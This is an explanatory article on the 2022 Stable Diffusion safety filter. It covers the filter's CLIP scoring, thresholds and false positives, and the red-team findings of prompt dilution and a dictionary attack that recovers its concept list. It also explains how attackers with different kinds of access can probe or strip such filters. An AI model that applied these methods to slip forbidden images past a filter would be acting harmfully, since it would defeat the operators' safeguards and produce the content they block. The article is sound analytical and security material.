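# Prompt dilution and dictionary attacks on image-generation safety filters

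## What an image-generation safety filter is and where it sits

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. A safety filter is a component of the generator that blocks prompts or finished pictures it classifies as breaking a content policy, such as a ban on sexual images. These filters work at a large scale. In November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

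Companies seldom publish their safety filters, so an early exception has drawn a lot of study. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, with a filter the developers had added three days earlier. That October, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) described two weaknesses in the filter. In prompt dilution, a user adds detail unrelated to a forbidden concept, which can lower the picture's score below the level at which the filter blocks it. The second weakness is that an outsider can recover the filter's list of forbidden concepts, which the developers published only in encoded form, with a dictionary attack, by encoding many likely words and comparing each result with the stored codes.

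### From prompt to picture

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder first converts a prompt, such as "a bicycle leaning against a red wall", into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, built so that similar meanings lie close together. Boykis explains in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that during training, the developers added noise to 2.3 billion real images and taught a network to predict how much they had added. To make a new picture, the system starts with random noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats, while the prompt's embeddings steer each step towards a bicycle and a red wall. All of this happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into a full picture at the end. The filter then checks the full picture. If the filter flags the picture, the user receives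 a black rectangle instead.

A safeguard can act at three points along this route. A prompt filter checks the user's text before image generation starts, either by looking for sensitive words or by scoring the text's embedding. This avoids generating a picture that may be blocked anyway, but the filter has to predict from the wording what the picture would show. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, gives the example of a request to illustrate fireworks being used to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. Two of the generators tested refused the request and two produced an image.

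Developers can also intervene inside the model. They can remove unwanted images from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1, or retrain a finished model to draw something acceptable when asked for a forbidden subject. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a paper on deleting concepts from image models, describes a lighter option, in which the system adds a safety term to each drawing step and leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. These measures change what the generator can draw or is likely to draw but block nothing, so they are not filters in the strict sense. Rando and colleagues thought careful selection of training images would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter, but they offered this as a principle and did not measure it.

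An output filter inspects the finished image, so it can catch prohibited content however innocent or strange the wording of the request. Stable Diffusion's filter works this way. Large services now tend to combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, lists checks on the request, on the inputs to the image model and on the result.

Because much of the filtering happens outside the generator, the same generator can behave very differently from one product to another. Cheng and colleagues sent DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model, harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy. OpenAI's programming interface refused 7.5 percent of them, and the ChatGPT website refused 88 percent.

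### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

An output filter checks whether a generated image shows forbidden content. Stable Diffusion's filter uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021, one for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so a program can compare an image directly with a phrase.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs, which gives more than a billion possible pairings of one image with one text, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training adjusted the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the correct pairs and lower the similarity of all the others. After training, a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a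 cat" had similar embeddings.

CLIP makes a filter easier to build because it needs only a phrase describing what to detect, whereas an ordinary image classifier needs thousands of labelled examples. Radford and colleagues showed that CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier network on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network had trained on. A designer who wants to block bicycles can encode the word "bicycle", store the result, and measure how close each new picture comes to it. The concept list, the fixed set of words or phrases that the filter compares its input with, can then be very short.

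The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

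CLIP embeddings in Stable Diffusion's filter have 768 numbers each, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. The word "bicycle" has the embedding (4, 3), and a photograph of a bicycle has (3, 4). The products are 4 × 3 = 12 and 3 × 4 = 12, which add up to 24. Each embedding has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. Dividing the sum by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A photograph of a bowl of soup has the embedding (−3, 4), so its products with the word's embedding are −12 and 12, and the similarity is 0. If the filter blocks images that score above a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the bicycle and lets the soup through. Doubling every number in the bicycle photograph's embedding to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because the sum and the photograph's length both double. In practice, programs first rescale every embedding to length 1, and *Generative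 Models* (2026) notes that the sum of products is then the cosine similarity.

Real CLIP scores are much lower than 0.96. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that, in a standard collection of captioned photographs, two images or two texts had an average similarity of about 0.3, while an image and a text averaged about zero. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which *Cross the Gap* (2025) calls the modality gap and attributes to the way CLIP trains. Because the average between images and texts is near zero, a score of 0.2 between a picture and a phrase is a meaningful sign of a match, and the thresholds in Stable Diffusion's filter are close to that value. A score of 0.2 does not mean that a bicycle makes up one-fifth of the picture, or that there is a 20 percent chance of a bicycle in it.

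A prompt filter that compares text with text could not use an image filter's threshold of 0.2 unchanged. If two unrelated captions already score about 0.3, that threshold would block most of what people type.

### Setting the threshold

A filter can block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a forbidden one through (a false negative). The threshold controls the trade-off between these errors. The scores below are invented examples for a filter whose only forbidden concept is "bicycle".

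| Picture | Score | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle against a white wall | 0.27 | blocked | blocked |
| Folded bicycle on a train | 0.22 | blocked | blocked |
| Child's tricycle (harmless) | 0.20 | blocked: false positive | allowed |
| Bicycle seen head-on at dusk | 0.19 | blocked | allowed: false negative |
| Round spectacles (harmless) | 0.15 | allowed | allowed |
| Bowl of soup (harmless) | 0.02 | allowed | allowed |

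With a threshold of 0.18, the filter blocks every bicycle but also a tricycle. At 0.21, it allows the tricycle but also the bicycle at dusk. No other threshold does better, because the tricycle scores higher than that bicycle, so any threshold low enough to block the bicycle also blocks the tricycle. Adjusting the threshold only changes which mistakes the filter makes. Making fewer mistakes overall requires scores that more reliably rank forbidden pictures above harmless ones.

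The programmers of Stable Diffusion's filter noted in a code comment, which Boykis reproduces, that a stronger setting makes the filter more likely to block benign images. Boykis herself asked for a picture of dolphins for a blog post and received a black rectangle. When Rando and colleagues requested photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had evidently placed the pictures of Trump near a forbidden concept. Fifteen pictures are a small sample, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means that false positives may affect some people or subjects much more than others.

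Commercial systems involve the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an image generator on conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat its safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5 percent of results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9 percent of permissible requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model decline requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9 percent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. Cheng and colleagues compared different companies' products and found that generators that responded safely to more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). The products differed considerably in design, and the harmless prompts were ones likely to trigger refusals, so the comparison is better evidence for the general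 pattern than for how any one filter would behave at a new setting.

The false-positive rate an operator can tolerate depends partly on volume. On a service that produces 4 billion pictures a week, almost all of them harmless, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a thousand would block about 4 million a week. An operator who finds that unacceptable will raise the threshold, and more forbidden pictures will then pass even when no one is trying to evade the filter.

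### Who can get past a filter

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove its filter rather than evade it. Stable Diffusion's code is public, and its check is a separate step after the picture is complete. According to Boykis, the 2022 version for local use came without the filter, and a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory was enough to run it. *OPSD-Erase* makes the same point about prompt filters and safety terms in the generation process, which protect only while they stay in place. Changes to the model's weights are harder to remove, but *Patronus* (2025), which proposes its own sturdier defence, argues that existing methods of this kind also fail against someone with full access to the model.

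Evasion therefore matters mostly when someone other than the user enforces the filter, such as a company that runs a generator on its own servers, or a small developer who has built an app on an open model and kept the filter that came with it. In these cases the user can change the prompt but cannot remove the filter.

Security researchers usually classify attackers by their access to the generator. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals and use them to calculate an effective input. *DiSCO* (2026) describes earlier black-box attacks as ones in which the attacker composes prompts without that access. Access to the filter is separate, since a person may hold an exact copy of it without controlling the service that uses it. If an app relies on Stable Diffusion's published filter, any user can download the same filter and run pictures through it on their own computer.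 They can read each picture's exact score, see how far it is from the threshold, and repeat the test as often as they like, and the app's operator will have no record of it.

A person without a copy of the filter learns only whether the service blocked or allowed each request. If the service uses several safeguards, they may not learn which one responded. Each attempt also leaves a record, and the operator can limit the number of requests or suspend the account. OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases of repeated misuse.

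Some filters fall between the two. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter for text and images that runs on the company's servers and returns a score for each category of harm, along with a yes or no. The scores help developers choose a threshold, but anyone probing the filter can also use them to see whether a small change has brought an item closer to passing, which a bare "blocked" would not reveal. OpenAI does not release the model and limits how often people may query it.

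Exploiting the two weaknesses in Stable Diffusion's filter requires different kinds of access. Rando and colleagues point out that prompt dilution requires neither a copy of the filter nor any knowledge of its concept list. An ordinary user of a hosted service can therefore try it, although having a copy would make it much easier to see what works. Their dictionary attack required the stored codes and the encoder that produced them. Stable Diffusion's developers had published the codes with the filter, and OpenAI had already released the encoder.

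## How the Stable Diffusion safety filter reaches its decision

The filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, compares each finished picture with 20 stored phrases. Seventeen of them are blocked concepts, and a close enough match with any one turns the picture black. The other three are "special care" concepts. Matching one of these doesn't block the picture, but it makes the filter slightly stricter about the 17. Rando and colleagues decoded the list and found that all the blocked concepts relate to sex or nudity and the special care concepts describe young children.

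### The steps of the check

A preprocessor first rescales the generated image's pixel values so that their average and spread resemble those of the images CLIP was trained on. CLIP's image encoder then converts the image into an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter never receives the user's prompt, and it does not need a text encoder because the developers computed the embeddings of the 20 phrases in advance with CLIP's text encoder and stored only those embeddings.

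The program next measures the picture's cosine similarity to each special care concept, and then to each blocked concept. Every concept has its own threshold. The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22 for the blocked concepts, with nine of the 17 at 0.19, and from 0.19 to 0.22 for the special care concepts. A comment in Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the filter, describes these values as hand-engineered. Separate thresholds make sense if some phrases score higher than others against almost any picture, but the filter's documentation doesn't help in judging the values. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, a research group that helped develop Stable Diffusion, has "More information needed" in most of its fields, including those for test data and results.

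If a blocked concept's similarity exceeds its threshold, the program sets every pixel in the picture to zero, which produces the black rectangle. Many people run the model with Hugging Face's Diffusers library. The company's *safety checker* calculates a result for each concept but passes on only a yes or no for the whole picture. The warning suggests trying again with a different prompt or a different seed, the number that fixes the random noise a picture starts from. It gives no reason for the block, so Boykis could only guess why her picture of dolphins had come back black.

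Despite its name, the code's "cosine_distance" function returns a similarity, so a higher value means a closer match.

### The rule and the 0.01 adjustment

Let v be the picture's embedding. The special care concepts have embeddings s₁ to s₃ and thresholds u₁ to u₃, and the blocked concepts have embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ and thresholds t₁ to t₁₇. The filter first sets an adjustment, a:

a = 0.01 if cos(v, sⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one special care concept j

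a = 0 otherwise

It then blocks the picture if, for at least one blocked concept i,

cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

After a special care match, the filter adds 0.01 to every score, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. A concept whose threshold is normally 0.19 then blocks any image that scores above 0.18.

Suppose a road-safety charity doesn't want its image generator to produce pictures of bicycles and is particularly worried about cycling in winter. Its filter has one blocked concept, "bicycle", with a threshold of 0.21, and one special care concept, "snow", with a threshold of 0.20. The numbers in this example are invented.

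| Picture | "Snow" score | Adjustment | "Bicycle" score | Score − 0.21 + adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle half-buried in snow | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.004 | blocked |
| Same bicycle on a dry road | 0.08 | 0 | 0.204 | −0.006 | allowed |
| Snowy mountain, no bicycle | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.050 | −0.150 | allowed |

The two bicycle images have the same score, but the filter blocks only the one with snow. The mountain image matches "snow" more strongly than either but passes, because a special care match has no effect unless a blocked concept is also close to its threshold. The adjustment is small, so a snowy bicycle image that scored 0.19 would still pass.

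Published descriptions of the filter differ on which way this adjustment works. In the main text of the paper by Rando and colleagues, the filter becomes stricter after a special care match. The pseudocode in their appendix sets the adjustment to 0 after a match and to 0.01 otherwise, which would make the filter more lenient towards pictures of children.

The code confirms the main text's account. In both Hugging Face's version and the extract Boykis quotes, the adjustment starts at 0 and becomes 0.01 after a match. The program then adds it to the score for each blocked concept. Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* (2023) contains two versions of the calculation, and both raise the scores after a match. Bumblebee's programmers, who rewrote the filter in another programming language, explained the step in a comment: "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept".

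An engineer who rebuilt the charity's filter from the appendix would therefore allow the snowy bicycle and block the one on the dry road. The pseudocode also wrongly resets the adjustment for each special care concept, so with three of them, only the last would count. In the real code, the adjustment stays raised after a match.

The two calculations in the 2023 file also differ slightly. One rounds each result to three decimal places before checking whether it is above zero, and the other does not round. Only the version without rounding flags a picture that exceeds a threshold by 0.0004. Few pictures will fall into so narrow a gap, but the difference could explain why two apparently identical copies of the filter occasionally give different results.

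### What one score per concept leaves out

CLIP produces a single embedding for the whole picture, so the filter has only one score per concept. That score does not indicate where a bicycle is, how large it is or whether there are two. The filter can therefore only black out the whole picture, rather than blur just the bicycle.

The 2022 filter checks each concept separately and blacks out a picture if any one of its 17 scores exceeds the threshold for that concept. A picture that exceeds one threshold by 0.001 is blacked out even if its other 16 scores are near zero, while a picture that falls 0.001 short of all 17 thresholds passes. A designer could instead have added the scores together or trained a small classifier to weigh them.

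The filter does not check directly for anything missing from its concept list. Rando and colleagues found that it let through violent and gory pictures, as one would expect from a list that contains only sexual concepts. CLIP may well place such pictures near words for violence, but the filter has no such words to compare them with. A filter whose only concept is "bicycle" will catch a motorcycle only if CLIP places it close enough to a bicycle. Boykis, who had worked in content moderation, noted that lists in that field can be "miles long" and expected this one to grow.

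A longer list can block more harmless pictures, however. One match is enough to block a picture, so adding a concept never unblocks any and may block more. Suppose that each of 17 concepts wrongly matched one harmless picture in a thousand. The filter would wrongly block one in a thousand if they all matched the same pictures, and 17 in a thousand if no two matched the same one. Concepts with similar meanings probably overlap a good deal, so adding an unrelated subject such as violence would tend to produce more false positives than adding another phrase about nudity.

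The filter's thresholds are stored in its weights file. Until a program loads that file, the code uses a placeholder value of 1 for each threshold. Cosine similarity can't be higher than 1, so a filter that runs without its weights will block nothing. A developer can catch this mistake by testing the filter on an image it should block.

### Harmless pictures that the filter blocked

In the swimming-pool test by Rando and colleagues, all the published pictures of Donald Trump that the filter blocked exceeded its threshold for "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). Some were also close to two other general labels for adult material.

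The filter had no access to the prompt, so it must have been triggered by something in the pictures rather than directly by Trump's name. The pool and the swimsuit weren't enough on their own, because the same prompt passed every time it named someone else. That leaves Trump's appearance, or something else that Stable Diffusion tends to draw when a prompt includes his name.

CLIP learned the label "NSFW" from whatever was common to the internet pictures that people had described that way. The label expresses a judgement about a picture, unlike a word such as "bicycle", which names something with a recognisable shape. People also use it for much besides nudity, including crude jokes and political insults. Pictures of Trump may have appeared with such text often enough for CLIP to connect them. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not released the training data, but it fits the finding that the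 strongest match was with a vague label and not with a phrase describing a body.

The same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed, depending only on the seed. If the true blocking rate is the 8 in 15 seen in the test, someone who tried three seeds would have about an 85 percent chance of getting at least one picture through. The advice to try again therefore works fairly well for any picture near a threshold, whether harmless or forbidden.

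Other harmless subjects have triggered the filter, including abstract art and Boykis's dolphins. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, a user reported that the filter had blocked a picture of a toy flying a plane. These are single anecdotes, so they confirm that false positives happen on ordinary subjects but can't show how often.

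*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejected Stable Diffusion's own filter as a way to measure how often image generators produced inappropriate pictures, citing its "high false positive rate". The researchers gave no figure for that rate, but their standard was not especially demanding, since they accepted another classifier that they estimated would wrongly flag roughly 10 percent of pictures. They still considered the built-in filter suitable for warning users and for keeping pictures off the screen, where a wrong decision matters less than it does in a measurement.

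They also found evidence that web data can strongly link a group of people with sexual content. They searched the English-language part of LAION, the public collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, for the 100 images that best matched each of 50 country names followed by "body". More than 90 percent of the images for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across all the countries. CLIP was trained on a different collection, so this does not prove that the filter treats pictures of Japanese people differently. But that collection also came from the internet, and if CLIP learned the same association, some harmless pictures of Japanese people would score higher than similar pictures of other people.

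The filter's model card quotes a warning from CLIP's developers at OpenAI, who found significant differences by race and gender when they used CLIP to sort photographs of people into categories that included crimes and animals. The differences changed when they changed the categories. Rewording the concept list of a filter built on CLIP could therefore change which people it wrongly blocks, even if the encoder and thresholds stay the same. An operator would need to repeat any bias test after each change to the list.

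### What has become of the filter since 2022

Newer open models generally do not ship with this filter, although anyone can still download it and add it to them. The weights were uploaded to the filter's public repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), on 22 August 2022, and the model card was added that November. The repository still contained the original weights in November 2025, so someone who installs the filter today gets the same concepts and thresholds that Rando and colleagues studied.

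Stability AI's next models left out the 2022 safety filter. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users worked out how to add it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose configuration doesn't include it. One user pointed out that the filter did not seem to be tied to a particular version of the model, which follows from its design, since it needs only a finished picture, whatever produced it. A second thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, describes the same situation for SDXL, a later and larger model. The standard Diffusers software for SDXL omits the filter, so developers who want it have to add the code themselves.

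For version 2, the developers relied on removing sexual images from the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* compared the two versions on 4,703 prompts written by real users, with ten pictures per prompt. In the sexual category, classifiers marked 35 percent of version 1.4's pictures as inappropriate and 29 percent of version 2's. The share fell much more, from 36 to 12 percent, on prompts that paired a nationality with the word "body". Across all seven categories, which included violence and self-harm, the share barely changed (39 and 40 percent). The classifiers made enough mistakes that small differences mean little, but the results do little to support the view that cleaner training data makes an output filter unnecessary.

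In *safety checking*, the hosting company Replicate describes a checker that it turns on for SDXL and Flux, a more recent family of models, when people use them through its website. Developers who use its API can turn the checker off, and Replicate gives false positives as a reason for doing so. Replicate says the checker prevents violent images as well as nudity. The 2022 concept list has nothing on violence, so either Replicate uses a different filter or its description overstates what the checker does.

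Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an open model, comes with filters for prompts and finished pictures, which cover intellectual property infringement as well as sexual content. Its licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or have people review the results, and the company may contact known operators at random to check. This requirement goes further than Stable Diffusion did in 2022, when the filter was an optional part of the software. It still depends on operators obeying the licence, and Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that a developer can't recall every copy of an open model.

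The company released the smallest model in the family, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not require filtering. Whether users encounter a filter therefore depends on who runs the model. NVIDIA, which offers it on its own servers as *flux.2-klein-4b*, refers users to a separate set of safeguards called Cosmos and tells them to add their own filtering.

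## How irrelevant detail lowers an image filter's score

Stable Diffusion's safety filter often blacks out the image when a prompt plainly requests a forbidden subject. Rando and colleagues tried a longer prompt that placed such a subject in an unrelated scene. About half the time, the model produced an explicit picture that passed the filter. They attributed the success of this prompt dilution to CLIP's use of a single embedding for the whole picture. If most of the details are unrelated to the forbidden concept, that embedding is some distance from the embedding of the concept's name.

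### How strong the 2022 evidence is

The researchers didn't say how many attempts they used to calculate the figure of one half. If five out of ten attempts passed, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. They published pictures from two other diluted requests without giving rates for them. They also gave no rate for a plain request, so their results can't show how much the added detail helped. They described their analysis as "not exhaustive". They also wrote that dilution bypasses the filter "reliably", but their examples prove only that the filter can fail in this way.

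A proper trial would be easy to run with a harmless concept. The road-safety charity with the bicycle filter could generate a few hundred pictures from a plain request for a bicycle, and the same number from longer requests with the same seeds. It would record every score and have a person check each picture for a bicycle, because the filter should pass pictures without one. A longer request tends to change both the size of the bicycle and the number of other objects, and either could lower the score, so the charity would also have to vary them separately.

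### A toy model of dilution

A simple model shows how extra detail could lower a score. Let c be the embedding of the word "bicycle", p the embedding of a picture of a bicycle alone, and q the embedding of the rest of a street scene, each with length 1. The bicycle alone has a similarity of s to the word, and the rest of the scene has a similarity of b. Suppose that the embedding of the complete picture is a weighted average of its two parts, in which the bicycle has a share a:

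v = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Comparing v with the word's embedding then gives

score ≈ a·s + (1 − a)·b

Take s = 0.24, b = 0.14 and a threshold of 0.19. These similarities are invented, but 0.19 is the commonest threshold in Stable Diffusion's filter. The filter blocks the bicycle on its own, which scores 0.24. If the bicycle's share falls to 0.4, the score is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.18, and the picture passes. The share at which the score equals the threshold t is

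a = (t − b) / (s − b) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5

so in this model the filter misses any bicycle that makes up less than half of the embedding.

The bicycle hasn't changed, and a person would still recognise it. The filter fails because a bicycle scores only 0.10 higher than an ordinary street, and the threshold lies in the middle of that gap. Each tenth of the share that the bicycle loses lowers the score by 0.01. The filter's special care adjustment is also 0.01, so a match with a special care concept would offset only one such drop. Rando and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that dilution would weaken the special care check too. In the charity's filter, a street scene with only a little snow might not match "snow" closely enough to trigger the adjustment.

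Against the real filter, dilution has to work on all 17 blocked concepts at once. This is harder than working on one, but perhaps only slightly, because the concepts are closely related and detail that lowers one score will probably lower the others.

### Where real embeddings depart from the model

The idea that a picture's embedding is a mixture of its parts has some theoretical support. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out where an ideal version of CLIP would place a picture of two objects. The picture's embedding should be as similar as possible to each object's embedding and as dissimilar as possible to everything else. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the embeddings of everything else roughly cancel out, so the best embedding points in the direction of the sum of the two objects' embeddings. This is the toy model with equal shares, except that Kang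 and colleagues rescale the sum to length 1.

The rescaling can change the result. Two arrows of length 1 that point in different directions have an average shorter than 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so calculating it means dividing the toy score by the length of v. If r is the similarity between p and q, that length is

|v| = √(a² + (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)r)

The SpLiCE paper reports an average r of 0.3 for two photographs. With that value and a share of 0.4, the length is 0.81 and the score rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The filter would then block the picture.

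The answer also depends on b. A value of 0.14 is high for content unrelated to bicycles, because the average similarity between pictures and phrases is near zero. The table compares the simple model with two rescaled versions, all with a threshold of 0.19.

| Bicycle's share | Simple model, b = 0.14 | Rescaled, b = 0.14 | Rescaled, b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
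| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.187: passes |
| 0.4 | 0.180: passes | 0.221 | 0.133: passes |
| 0.2 | 0.160: passes | 0.182: passes | 0.073: passes |

With rescaling and b = 0.14, a little extra detail slightly raises the score, and the picture passes only when the bicycle's share is below about 0.25. With b = 0.02, it passes at any share below about 0.6. All three versions let the picture through once the bicycle's share is small enough, but the threshold varies widely between them. The model therefore helps explain why dilution might work, but it can't predict whether a particular picture will pass.

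Plain averaging may also be a poor description of CLIP. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested it on the text side, with scenes of simple shapes. The researchers encoded a phrase for each object, such as "large red rubber sphere", and used the average of the encodings to search for the matching picture. The right picture was among the first ten results 9.4% of the time (Recall@10), against 23.0% for ordinary CLIP. Each phrase worked well on its own, so the averaging had lost information. The test covered search queries, not picture embeddings, but it is a reason to distrust exact numbers from a model built on averages.

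Finally, *a* is a share of the embedding, so measuring how much of the frame the bicycle fills doesn't give its value. Experiments on CLIP give some idea of what *a* depends on.

### Clutter, size and position

Kang and colleagues came closest to measuring dilution directly. They took photographs from COCO, a standard collection in which people have labelled the objects, and calculated the cosine similarity between each photograph and the name of each labelled object in it. The average similarity fell as the number of objects rose. Once a photograph had more than six to eight objects, their names matched it about as well as they matched pictures of random noise. Stable Diffusion's filter also uses cosine similarity to phrases, so this result is good evidence that crowded pictures score lower. But it is an average over all the labelled objects, so a large bicycle in a busy street may well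 keep a high score even if the cups and handbags around it score low.

Other work suggests that irrelevant detail would lower the score. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) used 3D software to make pictures with one large object and three small ones, then compared each picture's embedding with those of pictures showing a single object. With OpenAI's CLIP, the closest match was the large object 65 percent of the time, and each small object between 9 and 17 percent. The pattern was weaker in real photographs from COCO. When the researchers compared those photographs with the names of objects, as a filter does, the largest object was the closest match in 51 percent of cases and the smallest in 10 percent.

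The cause seems to be how CLIP's image encoder summarizes a picture. It divides the picture into small square patches and combines information from them into a single summary, which becomes the embedding. A larger object covers more patches and so contributes more to the summary. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much weight each patch received in the summary and found that larger objects received more in total. The encoder usually shrinks the picture first, often to 224 by 224 pixels, so a small bicycle also loses detail.

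Objects in cluttered photographs are usually also smaller, but *ILIAS* (2025) measured the effects of clutter and size separately. It tested searches for photographs of a particular object using SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP. Blanking out everything around the object raised the search score from 28.9 to 62.4. Cropping the picture to the object and enlarging it raised the score to 69.4, so most of the gain came from removing the surroundings and only 7 points came from enlarging the object. This supports the idea that irrelevant content lowers the score by itself, as well as by making the object smaller. But the test used a different model and compared photographs with one another, so a filter that compares pictures with phrases might behave differently.

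An object's position matters too. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture and had CLIP models choose between four descriptions of each. One of these models, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, chose correctly for 94.2 percent of the photographs with the object near the centre and 76.7 percent of the others. Stable Diffusion's filter uses the same encoder, according to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025).

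Those photographs also differed in object size and surroundings. When the researchers pasted small objects of a fixed size onto plain textures, the same encoder recognised 30.5 percent of those in the centre and 26.0 percent of those near the edge. The second test was much harder, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but position alone seems to have a modest effect on this encoder. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image search, where whole-picture embeddings work well for large or centred objects but less well for small or off-centre ones.

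### Whether the information is lost

A CLIP-based filter could miss a small object because the embedding no longer holds any information about it, or because comparing the embedding with a phrase fails to pick up the information it does hold. A better test of the same embedding could find the object only in the second case.

Chew and colleagues found signs that an image's embedding loses information about objects near the edge. They used SpLiCE, which describes an image's embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. For a photograph of a toy dog in the middle of a table, "dog" and "puppy" were among the words with the highest weights, but neither was among them when the dog was at the edge. Other parts of the encoder still held information about objects near the edge, so the researchers concluded that the loss happens when the encoder combines the image patches into a single embedding.

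A second experiment suggests that the embedding of a crowded picture still holds a good deal of information about individual objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from the embedding of the whole picture. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, but guessing among the eight colours would have given an accuracy of only about 0.12.

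In another test, the classifier had to decide whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 with up to 35 objects. Comparing the same embeddings with captions did no better than chance.

These tests measured whether CLIP connects a colour with the right object, which is harder than detecting that an object is present, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't estimate how much a filter's score would drop. The results do fit both parts of the explanation, that crowding makes an embedding less informative about each object and that cosine similarity to a phrase makes poor use of the information that remains. They also fit what Chew and colleagues saw, because SpLiCE can only find information that resembles a word's embedding.

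Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, used CLIP to list every object in a picture. On COCO's 80 kinds of object, its mean average precision (a measure of how well it ranked pictures that contain an object above those that don't) was 36.9 percent. They had expected 65.8 percent, based on its accuracy at naming one object per picture. They concluded that CLIP responds mainly to the most prominent object and treats the rest as context.

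Part of that shortfall would not affect a safety filter. Chen and colleagues scored the 80 labels against one another, so a strong match with "bus" lowered the score for "bicycle". Stable Diffusion's filter compares each concept's score with its own threshold, so a bus in the picture would not directly lower the score for another concept. The remedy Chen and colleagues used is more relevant to safety filters. They gave CLIP random crops of each picture, in which small objects filled more of the frame and scored higher. Some filters check a picture region by region for the same reason.

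There is less evidence from unsafe pictures. *VModA* (2025), a moderation system that zooms in on parts of a picture, flagged two examples that the methods it was compared with had missed. The unsafe part was some blood on the head of a frightening figure in one, and violence at the edge of what looked like a surveillance image in the other. These examples were chosen to show the new system's strengths, so they can't establish how common such misses are.

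### How the filter performs on labelled pictures

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter and seven other classifiers on 10,146 images, 4,048 of which they had labelled unsafe. The images were real photographs and other pictures from the web, along with AI-generated pictures from the Lexica gallery. Stable Diffusion's filter covers only sexual concepts, so they scored it only on the sexual category.

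They used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the proportion of blocked pictures that really are unsafe, and recall is the proportion of unsafe pictures that the filter blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.833 on the real-world pictures and 0.727 on the AI-generated ones. The F1 score alone doesn't show how often the filter made each kind of error, but if precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.727 would mean that 27 percent of the pictures it blocked were harmless and that it missed 27 percent of the unsafe ones.

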